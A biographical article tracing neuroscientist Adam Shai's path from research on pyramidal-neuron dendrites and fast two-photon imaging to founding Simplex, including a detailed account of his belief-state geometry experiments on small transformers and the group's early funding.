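# Adam Shai's career from experimental neuroscience to Simplex

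## Neuroscience research at Caltech, the Allen Institute and Stanford

Adam Shai is a neuroscientist who now works on interpretability, the study of how an AI model's internal workings produce its behaviour. In 2024 Shai and the physicist Paul Riechers founded Simplex, a research group that applies ideas from physics to transformers, the neural network design behind current language models. Developers usually train transformers to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Before Simplex, Shai spent more than a decade in experimental and computational neuroscience, first as a doctoral student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and then as a researcher at Stanford. Shai's biography from MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, starts with the Caltech doctorate and gives no undergraduate degree. The same text appears in *Adam Shai*, a staff page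 from Astera, the research institute that now houses Simplex. Neurotree's *Adam S. Shai*, an entry in a user-edited database of academic mentors and students, doesn't give an undergraduate degree either.

### Doctoral training

In the doctoral thesis *The Physiology and Computation of Pyramidal Neurons*, Shai (2016) attributes the choice of Caltech mainly to a conversation with the neuroscientist Christof Koch about consciousness, quantum mechanics and art, during a first visit in the winter of 2009. Koch and Francis Crick had proposed that scientists study consciousness by looking for its neural correlates, meaning the smallest set of neural events and mechanisms sufficient for a specific conscious percept. Koch became Shai's advisor, in 2010 according to Neurotree. Costas Anastassiou, then a postdoctoral researcher in Koch's laboratory, became a second mentor for the rest of the degree.

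In his third year, Shai joined Matthew Larkum's laboratory, first in Bern and then in Berlin, to learn patch clamping. In this technique, the experimenter presses a very fine glass pipette against a neuron's membrane and breaks through it to measure the cell's voltage or inject current. Larkum's group could do this on dendrites, the thin branches that receive a neuron's inputs, as well as on the much larger cell body. Shai also credits Larkum with a willingness to speculate about how the details of single cells might bear on large questions such as consciousness.

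While Shai was in Europe, Koch became chief scientific officer of the Allen Institute in Seattle. Shai followed and spent two years there in Hongkui Zeng's group. During the same period, Shai also had a desk in Markus Meister's laboratory at Caltech and took part in its meetings. By the defence on 8 December 2015, Shai had been based in four laboratories.

Caltech's record of Shai's thesis lists Meister as his advisor and Koch as a committee member, but in the acknowledgements Shai credits Koch as his advisor throughout and thanks Meister for giving him an academic home. The discrepancy is most likely administrative, since Koch's laboratory at Caltech had closed and Meister's was still running. The record also lists the degree subject as neurobiology, while the title page gives it as bioengineering.

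### Layer 5 pyramidal neurons as coincidence detectors

The thesis is about the pyramidal neuron, the main excitatory cell of the cortex. The neuron has one set of input branches near the cell body, called the basal dendrites, and another near the brain's surface, called the tuft, at the top of a long trunk called the apical dendrite. The cortex has six layers, numbered from the surface down, and a pyramidal neuron with its cell body in layer 5 has dendrites that reach all of them. The cell generates its output spikes close to the cell body, some 500 micrometres from the tuft, so a small voltage change in the tuft would fade before it had much effect.

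Earlier researchers had found much of the answer in rats, where channels in the dendrites can produce spikes of their own. Most of that work was on the hippocampus and the somatosensory and prefrontal areas of the cortex. In *Physiology of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, Shai, Anastassiou, Larkum and Koch (2015) studied the question in an area where many laboratories were by then recording neurons' responses without knowing in detail how the cells produced them.

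The group recorded from slices of brain 300 micrometres thick, cut from mice aged 35 to 62 days. Because a cut at the wrong angle would sever the tuft, Shai first located the visual area by showing moving gratings to a mouse and imaging its exposed brain. He then marked the spot with dye and worked out which slices kept the whole dendritic tree. In 13 experiments the group injected current directly into the apical dendrite, through pipettes placed between 72 and 497 micrometres from the cell body. The firing pattern depended on this distance. In one example, one second of current injected at 135 micrometres produced evenly spaced spikes that began at the cell body and travelled back up the dendrite. In another, at 442 micrometres, the dendrite fired first and the cell body followed with bursts.

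To test for calcium spikes, which are slow surges of voltage that calcium channels sustain in the upper dendrite, the group triggered three spikes at the cell body and raised their rate from 10 to 200 per second. At a critical frequency, the swell of voltage after the last spike suddenly grew. This frequency averaged 89.7 Hz across 66 cells, with a standard deviation of 17.1 Hz, and the swell grew by an average of 4.4 millivolts. In every experiment that also had a pipette on the dendrite, the dendrite's response jumped at a similar frequency, which links the change at the cell body to a calcium spike in the dendrite.

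In recordings like these, the group could not control which of a cell's many synapses were active, so it used a computer model that divides the neuron into many small compartments and calculates the voltage and channel currents in each. With a "hot spot" of calcium channels in the apical dendrite, the model reproduced both sets of recordings and had a critical frequency of 84 Hz. The group then scattered 175 synapses over the basal dendrites and 100 over the tuft and activated them at random moments within a tenth of a second. Basal input alone produced one spike at the cell body, and tuft input alone produced none. When both arrived together, the cell fired a high-frequency burst of four spikes, accompanied by a calcium spike in the dendrite. Adding the two separate responses would have given only one spike, so the burst is a sign that the two ends of the cell received input at the same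 time.

Halving the calcium conductance in the apical dendrites turned the burst back into a single spike, although the voltage that the same inputs produced below the threshold for spiking hardly changed. The group went on to vary the inputs over a wide range, from 0 to 300 basal and 0 to 200 tuft synapses per tenth of a second, at three levels of calcium conductance:

| Calcium conductance in the apical dendrites | Input needed for output above 100 Hz | Input needed for output above 150 Hz |
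|---|---|---|
| Full | More than 80 basal and 70 tuft | More than 110 basal and 90 tuft |
| Half | At least 120 basal and 120 tuft | Never reached |
| One quarter | Never reached | Never reached |

Blocking calcium made little difference when the tuft received little input, because the basal synapses alone then determined the output. When tuft input was strong, blocking calcium lowered the cell's maximum firing rate and raised the amount of basal input it needed to fire.

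A model with so many compartments and channels can reproduce a cell without making plain what the cell computes. Shai and colleagues therefore looked for the simplest formula that would give the same outputs. Write *b* for the number of basal inputs, *t* for the number of tuft inputs and *S* for a sigmoid, a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. The formula that worked best has roughly the form

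*output frequency* = *M*(*t*) × *S*(*b* − *T*(*t*)).

The cell's response to basal input follows a sigmoid. More tuft input raises the sigmoid's ceiling, *M*, and lowers its threshold, *T*. The group compared this "composite" model with two simpler ones, which pass basal and tuft input through separate sigmoids and either add or multiply the results. The composite model fitted the simulated data better than both. Its advantage shrank when the calcium conductance fell by three quarters, as expected if the interaction between basal and tuft input depends on the dendritic spike. As a check, the group estimated the ceiling and threshold separately at each level of tuft input, and the values agreed with those from the overall fit.

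The recordings show that these cells have calcium spikes in their dendrites and that these spikes accompany bursts at the cell body. The evidence that the cells detect coincident synaptic input, and that this depends on calcium conductance, comes from the simulation. The paper's closing proposal, that the mechanism could sharpen orientation tuning (a visual neuron's preference for edges at a particular angle), also rests on the simulation.

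The thesis also includes work on living rats. With Larkum and Lucy Palmer, Shai used patch clamping and calcium imaging of dendrites to study pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the somatosensory cortex. These cells produce NMDA spikes, which depend on a type of receptor at the synapse and stay local to a stretch of dendrite. Shai reports that many of these spikes together can make the cell fire during sensory stimulation. The general claim that dendritic spikes shape a neuron's output therefore has support from living animals as well as slices, even if the particular scheme for layer 5 rests on slices alone.

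### The link to consciousness

Shai studied these cells to understand consciousness. He opens the thesis by comparing consciousness to energy. In the seventeenth century, Descartes and Leibniz disputed whether *mv* or *mv*² was the real, conserved quantity of motion, and treated the question as one of first principles. Physicists later found uses for both quantities and stopped arguing about which was real. Shai expects a science of consciousness to progress in a similar way, and proposes to connect the brain signals that accompany conscious perception, the physiology of the cells that generate those signals, and a theory of what the cells compute.

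The thesis reviews evidence for signals that come late (from roughly 100 milliseconds after a stimulus), signals that spread widely across the cortex, and signals that seem to involve feedback from higher areas to lower ones. In the 1980s, for example, Kulics and Cauller had monkeys respond to stimulation of the forepaw. An early signal, about 50 milliseconds after the stimulus, tracked the strength of the stimulus, while a later one tracked whether the animal reported it. The later signal was absent in sleep and under anaesthesia, and depth electrodes traced it to current flowing into cells in layer 1, just below the brain's surface.

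Pyramidal neurons have their tufts in layer 1, one of the two layers where feedback axons end. Sensory input strongly excites the basal dendrites of layer 5 cells. Together with the coincidence result, this suggests that a layer 5 cell would burst when sensory input and feedback reach it at the same time. Pyramidal neurons also carry most long-distance signals in the cortex, so the bursts could help set up activity across many areas. Shai offers this as a possible mechanism for binding, the joining of features such as colour and shape into a single percept.

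Much of the argument is conjecture, and Shai presents it that way. In the abstract, Shai claims only to begin answering why the signals correlate with consciousness, and calls the final proposal "potential". The recordings cannot test the last step of the argument because they come from slices of mouse cortex, which perceive nothing. The thesis also includes experiments on feedback to the visual cortex, but the network model that would extend the idea from one cell to the whole cortex is still, in Shai's words, a "conceptual tool". The signals themselves are also open to dispute because comparing trials on which people did and did not notice a stimulus may pick out activity that leads up to awareness or follows from it, a weakness Shai acknowledges. One study in the review went beyond correlation. Sachidhanandam and colleagues silenced neurons in the whisker area of mice during the late phase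 of their response, and the animals stopped reporting touches to their whiskers. Silencing the early phase had the same effect, so the result shows that late activity is necessary for the report, but not that it has any special tie to experience.

### Stanford

After the doctorate Shai moved to Stanford, where Neurotree lists the neuroscientist Mark Schnitzer as his postdoctoral supervisor from 2016. The best-documented product of that period is a microscope that could film the living brain at up to 1,000 frames a second, described in *Kilohertz two-photon brain imaging in awake mice* (Zhang, Hernandez et al., 2019). Shai shares first authorship equally with Tong Zhang, Oscar Hernandez and Radosław Chrapkiewicz. Schnitzer is the corresponding author, and Zeng, who had hosted Shai in Seattle, is a co-author.

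A two-photon microscope uses a laser to make fluorescent molecules glow at its focus, which lets researchers see into tissue that scatters light. The usual design sweeps one focus across the tissue and produces 10 to 30 frames a second. Sweeping it faster leaves less time to collect light from each point, and a stronger beam heats and damages the tissue. The Stanford group split the laser into a 20-by-20 grid of 400 beams that swept the tissue together while a camera collected the light. Neighbouring beams were 15 micrometres apart. Tilting the grid by 2.9 degrees made each beam trace its own line, 0.75 micrometres from the next.

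With this instrument Zhang and colleagues followed individual fluorescent cells through small arteries in the brains of mice and saw the flow speed up and slow down with the heartbeat. They found that certain veins at the surface of the brain constrict faster than they dilate, at 6.5 per cent of their diameter per 100 milliseconds against 4.0 per cent, and that these quick changes disappear under anaesthesia. The microscope also helped neuroscientists time neural activity more precisely. Researchers often detect a neuron's spikes from the flash of a calcium-sensitive dye or protein, and a slow microscope blurs the timing of the flash. In Purkinje cells, large neurons of the cerebellum, the new microscope timed a sample of 177 spikes to within 6.8 milliseconds on average, compared with 48 milliseconds for 315 spikes under a conventional one. The difference is more convincing because the conventional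 microscope had the brighter indicator. However, the group made those recordings at 100 frames a second, a tenth of the new microscope's headline speed. The method reached only about 300 micrometres into the brain, and the group filmed in bouts of around 30 seconds with two minutes between them so that the cells could recover.

Meanwhile, Shai continued to work on dendrites. In *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity* (2022), Godenzini, Shai and Palmer studied mice that had learned to fear a sound. After the training, the sound evoked larger calcium responses in the tufts of auditory cortex neurons, but not in their basal dendrites, and the cells fired more. The experiments thus showed the two ends of a pyramidal neuron changing independently as an animal learned. Palmer and Godenzini worked in Melbourne, and Shai's affiliation was Stanford's CNC Program, as on the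 microscope paper.

Shai's last neuroscience experiments were on rats. In the podcast interview *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, Shai told Filan about training the animals on tasks to study how expectation and prediction affect sensory processing in the visual cortex. By Shai's account, which Shai admitted was simplified, the tasks were little more than a choice between left and right. Such simple tasks are normal in the field, where researchers who want to study an ability such as abstraction look for the most basic version that a rat can learn, then examine the brain while the rat performs it. In *Understanding intelligence*, an interview for Astera, Shai told Mahalingam (2025) that the aim was to reverse-engineer how neural activity leads to intelligent behaviour. ChatGPT's release at the end of November 2022 upset many of the assumptions behind these experiments,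 which Shai was still running about a week later. Shai had also been telling colleagues for years about computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies what an observer must remember about a process's past to predict its future, but had not found a way to use it.

Neither interview names the laboratory that ran the rat work. It may have been Schnitzer's, since the Neurotree entry gives no end date for the postdoctoral position. But the animals in the microscope paper were mice, and none of the publications Neurotree lists for Shai is about expectation in the visual cortex of rats.

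## The move from neuroscience to AI safety

Shai took about eight years to change fields, from a chance encounter with computational mechanics around 2016 to the founding of Simplex in 2024. For most of that time he was still running animal experiments.

### Computational mechanics

In the interview that Filan published in September 2024, Shai recalled discovering computational mechanics "eight years ago or something" through a paper he didn't really understand. That would have been around the time he finished his doctorate and moved to Stanford. The physicist James Crutchfield and colleagues had developed the field from chaos theory, which shows that some systems are impossible to predict far ahead, even with exact equations for their motion. The central idea of computational mechanics is that an observer can forget much of the past without predicting any worse.

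A simple example is a machine that prints a 0, then a 1, then the result of a fair coin flip (0 or 1), and then starts again. After one round the printout reads either 010 or 011, but the same pattern follows both, so someone who only wants to predict the machine can treat them as the same. After thirty symbols there have been ten flips, which gives 1,024 possible printouts, and the same pattern follows all of them. The observer only needs to remember which of the three steps comes next.

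The general rule is to merge two pasts whenever they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. The merged groups are called causal states, and these states and the probabilities of moving between them form a model called an epsilon-machine. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) showed in *Computational Mechanics* that this is the smallest model that still predicts accurately. It is a type of hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states with fixed probabilities and emits a visible symbol at each step.

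Shai told Filan that the theory captured what he had wanted to understand in neuroscience, which was how a dynamical process relates to the computation it performs. An experimenter can record a brain's activity from moment to moment without learning which differences in that activity matter to the computation. Under the merging rule, a difference matters only if it changes what can happen next. The forum series *Introduction to Computational Mechanics*, which Shai lists on his profile, adds that the standard theory of computation works for engineered machines but seems to be a poor fit for systems produced by evolution or training.

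Shai told Filan that he had found no use for the theory in the laboratory, but he wrote in a forum comment that it "really helped me think about computation in brains, and design experiments". Both statements can be true if the theory influenced which experiments he chose but he never used it to analyse the data.

### ChatGPT and GPT-4

When Shai tried ChatGPT, about a week after its release, he had firm ideas about what intelligent behaviour requires. He told Filan that he had expected some "secret sauce" in the biology, perhaps recurrence (loops that feed a network's activity back into itself) or the complicated structure of dendrites, the subject of his thesis. ChatGPT could hold a conversation, a far harder task than any he was giving his rats.

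Learning how transformers work made the shock worse. Within a transformer, each layer passes its results forward to the next and nothing loops back. Much of the arithmetic is also linear, meaning weighted sums, although Shai notes that the nonlinear parts are important. If ChatGPT had depended on loops and dendrite-like units, its abilities would have supported his view of intelligence. But the design seemed to him too plain to produce such behaviour. A transformer's output does loop back in one way, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input, but this is far from the rich internal feedback that Shai had in mind.

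OpenAI released GPT-4 a few months later, in March 2023. Shai concluded from this that ChatGPT was not a one-off and that such systems could improve quickly.

Shai found the episode emotionally difficult, partly because ChatGPT had challenged his ideas about intelligence more than almost any neuroscience paper he had read in some time. He told Filan that he still often feels a tension between the safety implications of these systems and their intellectual interest. In the later interview with Mahalingam, Shai said it was "even scarier" to realise what intelligence at this scale might do to society. He also described artificial networks as an opportunity, because researchers can inspect everything in them and study behaviour as complex as they like. Neuroscientists have to choose between human brains, which are hard to observe, and rat brains, which are easier to observe but produce simpler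 behaviour.

### Forum writing before and after ChatGPT

Shai told Filan that he started thinking about changing fields after using ChatGPT. His writing on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, two linked discussion sites for AI safety, shows that he was already interested in the subject.

The firmest evidence is *Beyond Kolmogorov and Shannon* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Shai, 2022), posted on 25 October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT came out. The post introduced Crutchfield's framework as one of the most promising approaches to understanding transformers. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an AI safety researcher, later brought Shai and Riechers together. The post uses the same machine, with its 0, 1 and coin flip, to argue that two familiar measures of complexity miss the structure of data. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces a string exactly. For a million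 symbols, such a program has to store about 333,000 coin flips, at one bit each, but only 1.58 bits for the machine's position in its cycle. Shannon entropy measures uncertainty. If you only count the symbols, 0 and 1 are equally common, so the entropy is at its maximum and the string looks like pure coin flipping.

Adam Scherlis objected in the comments that information theorists would normally measure the string differently, by how uncertain each symbol is given the ones before it. Developers use the same measure to train language models. The objection is sound. Once an observer uses the preceding symbols, the average uncertainty falls from one bit per symbol to a third of a bit, because only every third symbol is random. This figure doesn't include how much the observer must remember to predict that well, which computational mechanics addresses. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that the post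 was not meant as an attack on information theory, and that Shai had wanted more academic caveats. Shai and Gietelink Oldenziel never wrote the rest of the planned series.

Two comments are probably even older. In one, Shai recommended Crutchfield's work to John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who was looking for "natural abstractions", summaries of a system that keep only the information that matters far away. Shai suggested that grouping a system's pasts by how they constrain its future would show how far, and in what ways, one can compress it. Wentworth's post, *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis: Project Update*, appears to date from 2021. If Shai replied soon after, he was recommending computational mechanics to AI safety researchers about a year before ChatGPT's release.

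The other comment answers a post on how alignment researchers can gain knowledge about their subject. "I do experimental neuroscience," Shai wrote, and he argued that his field was also unsure which questions to ask. Neuroscientists at least have brains to examine, but they don't have a good grasp of what to look at in them. The present tense shows that he had not yet changed field, but he could have written the comment before or after ChatGPT came out, since he was still in the laboratory at the time of its release.

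In his early posts, Shai mostly asks what it means for a physical system to compute. In *Pondering computation in the real world*, he describes an electrical circuit that adds two binary digits and shows the answer with a red and a green light. If the meanings of the lights are swapped, the circuit computes a different function even though it behaves in the same way. Shai concludes that a computation can't depend on the dynamics alone, and that an observer must be involved somehow. He then says that interpretability lacks a formal account of how the mechanisms it finds relate to information. He also claims that Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, are the wrong language for natural computation because they have no source of randomness. Some readers disagreed, and one pointed out that probabilistic versions already exist. In that discussion Shai calls the October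 post "recent", so he probably wrote this one in late 2022.

*Some thoughts about natural computation and interactions* tries to do without the outside observer. Shai proposes that two patterns of firing neurons are different computational states only if they constrain the brain's future in different ways. This is the merging rule from computational mechanics, applied to a brain. In his example, when someone looks at a star with the naked eye, many different states of the star have nearly the same effect on the brain and so count as one. When the person uses a telescope, those states have different effects, and the brain can tell them apart. The post is a sketch, and Shai labels it "ramblings".

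Shai wrote *Learn the mathematical structure, not the conceptual structure* while studying transformers, probably after the release of ChatGPT, which is when he remembers digging into the architecture. At the end of high school he had read many popular accounts of quantum mechanics and could talk about Schrödinger's cat, but he felt that he understood the subject only when he found a description of its mathematics as an arrow that moves according to a linear equation, plus some rules for measurement. He concludes that someone who is stuck should look for the mathematical structure of a subject, even in an informal explanation. He gives predictive coding, a theory of the brain as a prediction system, as an example of a topic that people, including himself, discuss too loosely.

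Shai also posted a question on the forum, *What is a world-model?* The term usually means an internal representation that lets a system predict its surroundings, and people often argue about whether language models have one. He returned to the term in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), the write-up of his first experiment with Riechers. There he calls the term contentious and says he did the work partly to make such arguments precise.

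Shai was already writing about computational mechanics and transformers on the forum before ChatGPT, which qualifies the story he tells in interviews. ChatGPT made the subject seem more urgent and led him to leave neuroscience for it.

### The collaboration with Paul Riechers

Shai met Gietelink Oldenziel at a gathering of the rationalist community, which he says he attended without an invitation. He told Filan that this was almost two years before their conversation, and the joint post shows that the two had met by October 2022. They talked about rats and about minimum description length, the principle that the best explanation of data is the one that compresses it most. Shai said the principle sounded like a less principled version of computational mechanics. The two then looked for a way to apply computational mechanics to neural networks.

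Gietelink Oldenziel later wrote to Riechers, whom he did not know, that computational mechanics was the answer to AI safety. Riechers knew the theory far better than Shai did. He had encountered it around 2005 as an undergraduate, in a class Crutchfield taught at the University of California, Davis, and later earned a doctorate in Crutchfield's group. He had also worked on quantum information and thermodynamics, with a recurring interest in the limits of prediction. He had never been impressed by neural networks, which people in Crutchfield's group dismissed around 2016 as an unprincipled way of cramming data into an architecture. By the time Gietelink Oldenziel wrote, image generators and ChatGPT had unsettled Riechers, but he didn't think he had anything to contribute.

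Shai and Riechers raised the same objection, that a transformer seemed to have no dynamics to study. Computational mechanics describes how a system changes over time. A recurrent network is an obvious candidate for it because the network carries an internal state from one step to the next, but a transformer has no such recurrence.

The answer was to follow the text symbol by symbol, as the model reads it. An observer might know the machine's rules but start watching at an unknown moment. If the first symbol they see is a 1, the odds are two to one that it came from the second step and that a coin flip comes next, because the machine always prints a 1 at its second step but does so only half the time at the flip. If another 1 follows, the two symbols must have been the fixed 1 and then the flip, because a 0 always follows a flip. The observer then knows that the next symbol will be a 0. At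 each point the observer has a belief state, a set of probabilities over the machine's hidden states given the symbols seen so far, which changes with each new symbol.

A transformer can do something similar without a loop. It keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and the list for one token can draw on all the tokens before it. If these numbers encode a belief state, the belief will change from token to token as the model reads its context, and that change is a dynamical process. Riechers pointed out to Filan that, by a result of Shalizi and Crutchfield, a perfect predictor of the next token must also predict the entire future as well as possible. This suggests why a model trained only to predict the next token might track more than that. Real models are not perfect, so the group still had to test this hypothesis.

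Riechers credits Gietelink Oldenziel with persuading him that dynamics through the context mattered, though he only later worked out why. Shai had contacted Sarah Marzen, another researcher in computational mechanics, after what he remembers as a frustrating day with the rats. Eventually all four began meeting. Riechers estimated that he had started talking to Shai "almost a year" before the interview, which would be about autumn 2023. Shai taught him the details of transformers. Both still held academic posts and did the research on the side.

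A grant from Lightspeed, a programme that made quick funding decisions, paid for the initial work, according to the write-up of the first experiment, which gives neither a date nor an amount. The work continued while Shai was an affiliate at PIBBSS, a programme that supports AI safety researchers. He told Filan that he had been an affiliate for six months, and he already was one when the write-up appeared in April 2024, so he probably started around the beginning of that year. The grant came earlier, most likely in 2023. Riechers was a MATS scholar at the beginning of 2024. Someone had warned him that the programme might be too junior, but it surrounded him with people who knew machine learning, which had not been his strength. He had been about to take a post at a Spanish university that would have led to tenure, but decided that he needed to dedicate himself to the new research.

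## The first experiment with Paul Riechers and the founding of Simplex

Shai posted the collaboration's first result, *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, on the AI Alignment Forum on 16 April 2024. A fuller paper with the same title followed in May, and the group presented it in December at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Shai wrote the paper with Riechers, Marzen, Gietelink Oldenziel and Lucas Teixeira of PIBBSS. To test whether a transformer tracks belief states, the group designed the process that generated the text it was trained on, so they could work out in advance what those states should be.

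### Belief states in a three-state process

A hidden Markov model has one matrix of probabilities for each symbol it can emit. In the matrix *T* for a given symbol, the entry in row *i* and column *j* is the probability that the process, when in state *i*, emits that symbol and moves to state *j*. Write the observer's belief state as a row of numbers, *η*, with one entry for each hidden state. When the observer sees a symbol, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

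*η*′ = *ηT* / (the sum of the entries of *ηT*).

The multiplication gives each state a weight, and the division makes the weights add up to one.

The group's main test used Mess3, a process that Marzen and Crutchfield had defined in earlier work. It has three hidden states and emits the letters A, B and C, one of which belongs to each state. Two numbers control it, *x* = 0.05 and *α* = 0.85. (Shai added these settings to the forum post after readers who computed the beliefs for themselves got a different picture.) At each step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability *x*, so it stays where it is nine times out of ten. It then emits the letter of the state it has arrived in with probability *α*, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. The matrix for the letter A is therefore:

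| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 1 | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| From state 2 | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| From state 3 | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.9 × 0.85.

An observer who has seen nothing gives each state a probability of one third. If the first letter is A, the weights are a third of each column's total in the matrix for A, and the new belief is (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). If B comes next, the same calculation with the matrix for B gives about (0.355, 0.593, 0.052). The observer now favours state 2 but still gives state 1 more than a third, because the process seldom changes state and state 1 sometimes emits B. A second A would have raised the probability of state 1 to about 0.975.

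A belief over three states is a point in a triangle, the simplex. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre stands for equal belief in all three. Each letter moves every point in the triangle by a fixed rule that favours one corner. The three rules produce three smaller, distorted copies of the whole triangle. Applying them again produces nine, and so on without end. The result is a fractal, a shape that repeats its structure at ever smaller scales.

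Riechers told Filan that a fractal generally appears when the current hidden state and the next symbol don't determine the next hidden state, as in Mess3. They do determine it in the 0, 1, coin-flip machine, and an observer of that machine can reach only a few different beliefs. Shai described the contrast between Mess3's three hidden states and the infinitely many beliefs an observer can hold about them as a "super core conceptual lesson" for someone from neuroscience. He and others in his part of the field had often said that the cortex runs a predictive model, but they had pictured a model that generates data and treated inference as a detail.

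### The test on a small transformer

The group trained a four-layer transformer on letters from Mess3 without showing it the hidden states. It could see ten letters at a time, and its residual stream held 64 numbers for each letter. Training ran for a million rounds, each on 64 new sequences. According to *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, each layer had one attention head, the component that brings in information from earlier letters; the forum version gives four per layer.

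After training, the group ran every possible input through the network and recorded the 64 numbers at the end of the last layer. The update rule gave the correct belief for each input, and the group used linear regression to find the single set of weights that best converted the 64 numbers into the three probabilities. The converted values, plotted in the triangle, closely reproduced the predicted fractal. The mean squared error was 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical miss of about two percentage points.

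A regression on 64 numbers might find a pattern that isn't there, so the group ran several controls. When they kept the fractal but shuffled which input belonged to which point, the regression placed every point at the centre of the triangle. When they fitted the weights on 20 per cent of the data and tested them on the rest, the error hardly changed. The fractal was also missing at the start of training and sharpened gradually, and the error of the fit fell as the network got better at predicting letters.

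One forum reader warned others not to get carried away by the picture, suspecting that the plotting method made smooth data look fractal. Shai replied that the picture was just a linear projection of the activations. Such a projection can stretch, rotate or flatten a cloud of points, but it can't put nested holes into a solid one. The reader, who had said that this would settle the matter, withdrew the comment. Shai also pointed out that a hidden Markov model picked at random will often have a fractal. The shape is therefore less remarkable than it looks. It follows from Bayes' rule, and the finding is that a linear formula can recover the three probabilities from the network's activations.

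Mess3 has a more serious weakness as a test. The probability that the next letter is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in state 1, and the same formula holds for B and C with the other two states. A plot of next-letter probabilities is therefore the same fractal at about two-thirds the size, so a network that tracked only those probabilities could have passed.

### The second process

The paper dealt with this problem by adding a process called Random-Random-XOR, or RRXOR. It repeatedly emits two random bits followed by a third, which is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ. It has five hidden states, and an observer can reach 36 different beliefs about them. Many of these beliefs give the same prediction for the next symbol. Suppose one observer knows that a new group of three is about to start, while another has just seen a group start with a 0. Both expect a 0 or a 1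 with equal probability, but the second also knows that the symbol after that will match it. A network that treated the two situations alike would lose no accuracy on the next symbol but would do worse on the one after.

The group found the 36-point pattern only when the regression used the activations of all the network's layers together. They measured the distance between each pair of points in the network's version of the pattern. Distances between the true beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these distances, and distances between next-symbol predictions for 31 per cent. The comparison favours the beliefs somewhat, since the group had fitted the regression to them. But the fit also improved as the network got better at predicting, as it had for Mess3. RRXOR is much better evidence than the fractal that the network keeps information about more than the next symbol. In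 a later review of the forum post, Shai said the most concrete thing he would change was its omission of RRXOR.

A plausible explanation for the pattern's absence from the last layer is that the network uses that layer's output only to predict the next symbol. No attention head can carry the output forward to later positions, so any distinction that doesn't affect the next symbol is useless there. Shai told Filan that the group had not been looking for this effect and realised only afterwards that the theory explained it. Riechers was less satisfied, because he could see why the network didn't need to keep the information but not why it discarded it.

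Computational mechanics also doesn't explain why the beliefs should be readable by a linear formula, and Shai admitted that he had no good explanation either. Perfect prediction doesn't require it, since Rick Goldstein built a transformer by hand that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear pattern therefore reflects what training tends to produce.

One process has three hidden states and a vocabulary of three symbols, and the other has five hidden states and two symbols, whereas language models use more than 50,000 tokens. Filan asked how worried to be that the results would change with a hundred states, or infinitely many. "You should be excited, not scared," Shai replied. But he accepted that the smallest process able to generate the text of the internet would have far more states than any model's residual stream has dimensions. A real language model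 would have to compress its beliefs, and the group did not yet know how it would do this. The group also had not shown that the network updates its beliefs by anything like Bayes' rule, because finding the right beliefs at each position doesn't show how the network gets from one to the next.

Shai had begun to look at those steps. In the Mess3 network, the first stage turns the three letters into three points. The first attention head produces a filled triangle, and adding this to the three points gives three triangles arranged in a triangle. Later stages stretch the shape and open more holes in it. In *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues later found that these intermediate shapes are also fractals, related to the ideal one but different from it.

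### Founding and early funding

The forum post ended by announcing that Shai and Riechers had received funding to start Simplex. In the later review, Shai recalled that the seed money arrived just before the post made the result public, but that their ability to raise more money and attract staff depended heavily on the post.

Mahalingam asked the founders why they had left academic careers. Riechers said that they had tried "the smallest possible thing we could" and that it worked better than they had hoped. They also saw no existing programme that aimed to solve interpretability completely. Riechers told Filan that the work was both exciting research and a "moral imperative". Shai wrote in the review that he had found the change of field stressful and often wondered whether he could contribute anything, so the forum's warm reception was "a big deal" for him.

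In mid-2024 the founders asked for money on Manifund, a website where donors can fund individual projects. They set out a two-year plan in three parts:

- They would stress-test the theory on larger networks and on data more like natural language, which has nested structure and mixes many different sources.
- They would build benchmarks for the tools that other safety researchers use.
- They would develop a "science of AI cognitive abilities", with precise definitions of abilities such as learning from examples in a prompt and generalising to unfamiliar data.

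Simplex was then just the two of them, and they wanted to hire two research scientists and two research engineers for a year. The scientists would extend the theory to imperfect predictors and to the constraints that attention imposes. The engineers would write software for defining processes, training networks on them and analysing the results.

As evidence of outside interest, the founders described a hackathon they had run in June 2024 with PIBBSS and Apart, another AI safety organisation, in which eight small teams took part. One team found the predicted belief patterns in recurrent networks, which Shai and Riechers had originally thought better suited to the theory. Another found that networks with too little capacity keep a coarser version of the pattern, as the theory predicts. These results gave early support on two points that the first experiment had left open, although teams at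 a hackathon have little time to check their results.

The request also described how the programme could fail. If the important facts about a model come from the details of its architecture, a theory that ignores architecture might in the worst case be useless for interpretability. The theory also applies most naturally to perfect prediction, which real models don't achieve. Like every other approach, it would have to work on the largest models.

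The publicly recorded sums are modest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed $75,500 for "Shai Interpretability Research" in the second half of that year, with $57,500 in the first instalment. This is almost certainly the Lightspeed grant that paid for the initial work. The founders reported a seed donation to Simplex from the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund but did not give the amount. They had also applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn to make. While they waited for its decision, Shai told a commenter on Manifund that they had $30,000 in speculation grants, which the fund pays out before a round is complete.

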